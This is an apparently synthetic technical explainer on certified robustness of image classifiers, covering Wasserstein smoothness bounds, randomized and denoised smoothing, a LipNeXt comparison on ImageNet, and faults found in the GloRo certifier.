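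3. The loss is at most M, and the average of |u² − 1| is at most the average of u² plus 1, which is 2. The second derivative is therefore at most 2M/σ² in size, in every direction.

Yang and colleagues' proof bounds the whole matrix of second derivatives at once, and one step omits a factor equal to the number of inputs. Bounding one direction at a time repairs the proof without changing the result. The bound is also somewhat loose. The average of |u² − 1| is 0.97, and because u² − 1 averages to zero, subtracting M/2 from the loss halves its largest absolute value without changing the second derivatives. The constant is therefore at most 0.484 · M/σ².

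A loss that jumps from 0 to M at a decision boundary has no finite Lipschitz constant. Averaging turns the jump into an S-shaped curve that rises over a distance of a few σ.

With σ = 0.5, the smoothness bound is 8M. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, M is 1, and γ only has to exceed 8 when it multiplies half the squared distance moved, compared with about 10⁵⁴ from the layer-by-layer estimate for a smooth version of ResNet-50. A similar calculation with one derivative bounds the slope of the averaged loss by 0.4 · M/σ, or 0.8 here. At the adversary's best point, this slope equals γ times the distance moved. The adversary can therefore move an image by at most 0.05 at γ = 16, and by at most 0.2 with the sharper constant and γ = 4. These distances are of the same order as the smaller radius that LipNeXt certifies, about 0.14.

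The guarantee covers only the averaged loss, so the network has to run on noisy inputs after training as well. The average has no formula, so it has to be estimated by sampling. For losses between 0 and M, 10,000 samples estimate the average at one input to within 0.019 · M with 99.9% confidence. An average over a few fixed samples still has all the kinks of the original network, so the inner search has to use fresh noise at each step and gets only approximate gradients.

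### Did Yang and colleagues use the bound to set γ?

Yang and colleagues used values of γ too small to meet this condition on CIFAR-10. At their default noise level of σ = 0.1, the threshold for γ is 200M, where M is the upper limit on the loss. Their cost was the plain squared distance, which halves the threshold to 100M, and the sharper constant would lower it to about 24M. Their values of γ ranged from 0.25 to 5. Even the largest would meet the sharper condition only if the loss never exceeded about 0.2, while a uniform guess among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so no finite γ meets the condition unless the loss is capped. In explaining weaker results on other datasets, they write that "there is no good reference for the selection of the parameter γ".

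Another problem is that their definition of the Wasserstein ball counts the noise as part of the adversary's movement. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 adds about 31 to the average squared distance. The budgets they report for CIFAR-10 are all below 2.4, so they can't include the noise. Applying the duality formula to the averaged loss, and counting only the adversary's changes to x toward the distance, avoids the problem.

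As a training method, the noise seemed to work well. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept 66.93% accuracy under a 20-step attack of length 0.92, compared with 50.43% for TRADES. ReLU also did better than ELU, which makes sense if the noise already provides the smoothness. But the advantage mostly disappeared in certified accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet was about the same as that of an earlier noise-based training method, or slightly lower. Part of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the added noise making the attack less effective.

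### Certificates for single images

Randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019, uses the same noise to certify individual predictions. The smoothed classifier predicts whichever class the base network chooses most often when the input is x + z. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate the theorem. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the prediction can't change within a radius of

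(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p₂ is at most 1 − p₁, the radius is at least σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5, this gives 0.13 for p₁ = 0.6, 0.64 for 0.9 and 1.16 for 0.99.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d, which moves the cloud of noisy images with it. Among all base networks that choose the top class with probability p₁ at the original image, the one whose probability falls the most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the move. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). Equivalently, σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 as a function of the image. Randomized smoothing is therefore also a margin certificate, but its Lipschitz constant comes from the noise.

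p₁ is not known exactly, so the method runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound on p₁. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 copies and allows an error probability α of 0.001, so the procedure overstates the radius at most once in a thousand attempts on average.

The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p₁ is only α^(1/n), here 0.99931, so with σ = 0.5 no image can have a certified radius above 1.6. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 1.9. The cap also grows in proportion to σ, but more noise makes the images harder to recognize.

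Smoothing is slow. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image on one consumer GPU. At that speed, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take eight days, so papers on smoothing usually test about 500 of them. With 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

Hu, Zou and colleagues object that even a 0.1% error rate can be unacceptable in security and finance, and that the number of copies grows exponentially as the permitted error rate falls. The first objection is fair for some applications, but the second overstates how many copies are needed. When all copies agree, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many copies for the same radius.

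### Removing the noise before classifying

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead removes the noise from each copy before passing it to a pretrained classifier. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser and a classifier combined. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, as the denoiser and ran it for a single step at the noise level that matches σ.

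The cleaned image differs from the original by σ times the error in the predicted noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 this difference grows with σ, which moves the images away from those the classifier was trained on. They trained the classifier on noise chosen to make these errors as harmful as possible, and report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Sun and colleagues instead choose σ separately for each image. They prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified radius. A second smoothed network selects σ and certifies a radius within which that selection stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's. On ImageNet, their method certified more images than an earlier adaptive method at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 certified more than either at all three. At radius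 1, the fixed σ certified 52.4% of the images and their method 48.0%.

### Comparing the two routes

The published ImageNet results allow a direct comparison at radius 1 and an indirect one at 36/255. Certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, so a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at 0.5 is a lower bound on its certified accuracy at 36/255. In this table, "accuracy" for the smoothed classifiers is certified accuracy at radius 0.

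| Method | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | at least 64.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 1 | 56.0% | at least 47.8% | 47.8% | 37.4% |

At radius 1, smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, and its accuracy is 33 points higher. The gap is far too large to come from testing on few images. The denoiser and classifier together have about 860 million weights, fewer than half as many as LipNeXt, so model size doesn't explain the gap either. The pretrained parts probably help a great deal, since LipNeXt has to learn everything under its orthogonality constraint.

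Smoothing also reduces accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the BEiT-large classifier in this setup is 88.6% accurate on ordinary images, so adding and removing noise reduces accuracy by about 14 percentage points at σ = 0.5 and about 33 at σ = 1.

Smoothing is clearly the better choice at present for applications that can accept thousands of runs per image and a small chance that the certificate is wrong. LipNeXt suits applications that need the certificate to be certain or immediate. Even a radius of 1 is small for an ImageNet picture, because changing every color value by one brightness step moves the image by about 1.5.

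### Errors in the certifiers

A certificate also depends on the code that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in the original GloRo software.

The most serious problem was a bug in how the software calculated Lipschitz constants for layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with no robust training and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last. Because the changes cancel, the network behaves the same and its true Lipschitz constant hardly changes. But the software computed a tiny constant and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the roughly 9,840 images counted as certified.

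The second fault was that the software certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to find an input that produces such an output. The third fault came from rounding, which made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero when the weights were extremely small.

GloRo estimates each layer's norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. LiResNet does the same, so its ImageNet certificates aren't strictly proofs. The error is probably small. If the estimates were 0.14% too low per layer, the average for random matrices after 100 rounds, the certified radius for a 15-layer network would be about 2% too large.

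Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs that code meets its specification. The certifier computes an upper bound on each layer's norm, using a slower method that can't underestimate the norm, and combines these into a bound for every pair of classes. It then certifies an output only if the top score exceeds each other score by more than the radius times the bound for that pair. It calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own, although some rounding issues remain outside the certifier. They applied it to networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. It handles only dense layers with ReLU, so it can't yet check LiResNet, BRONet or LipNeXt.
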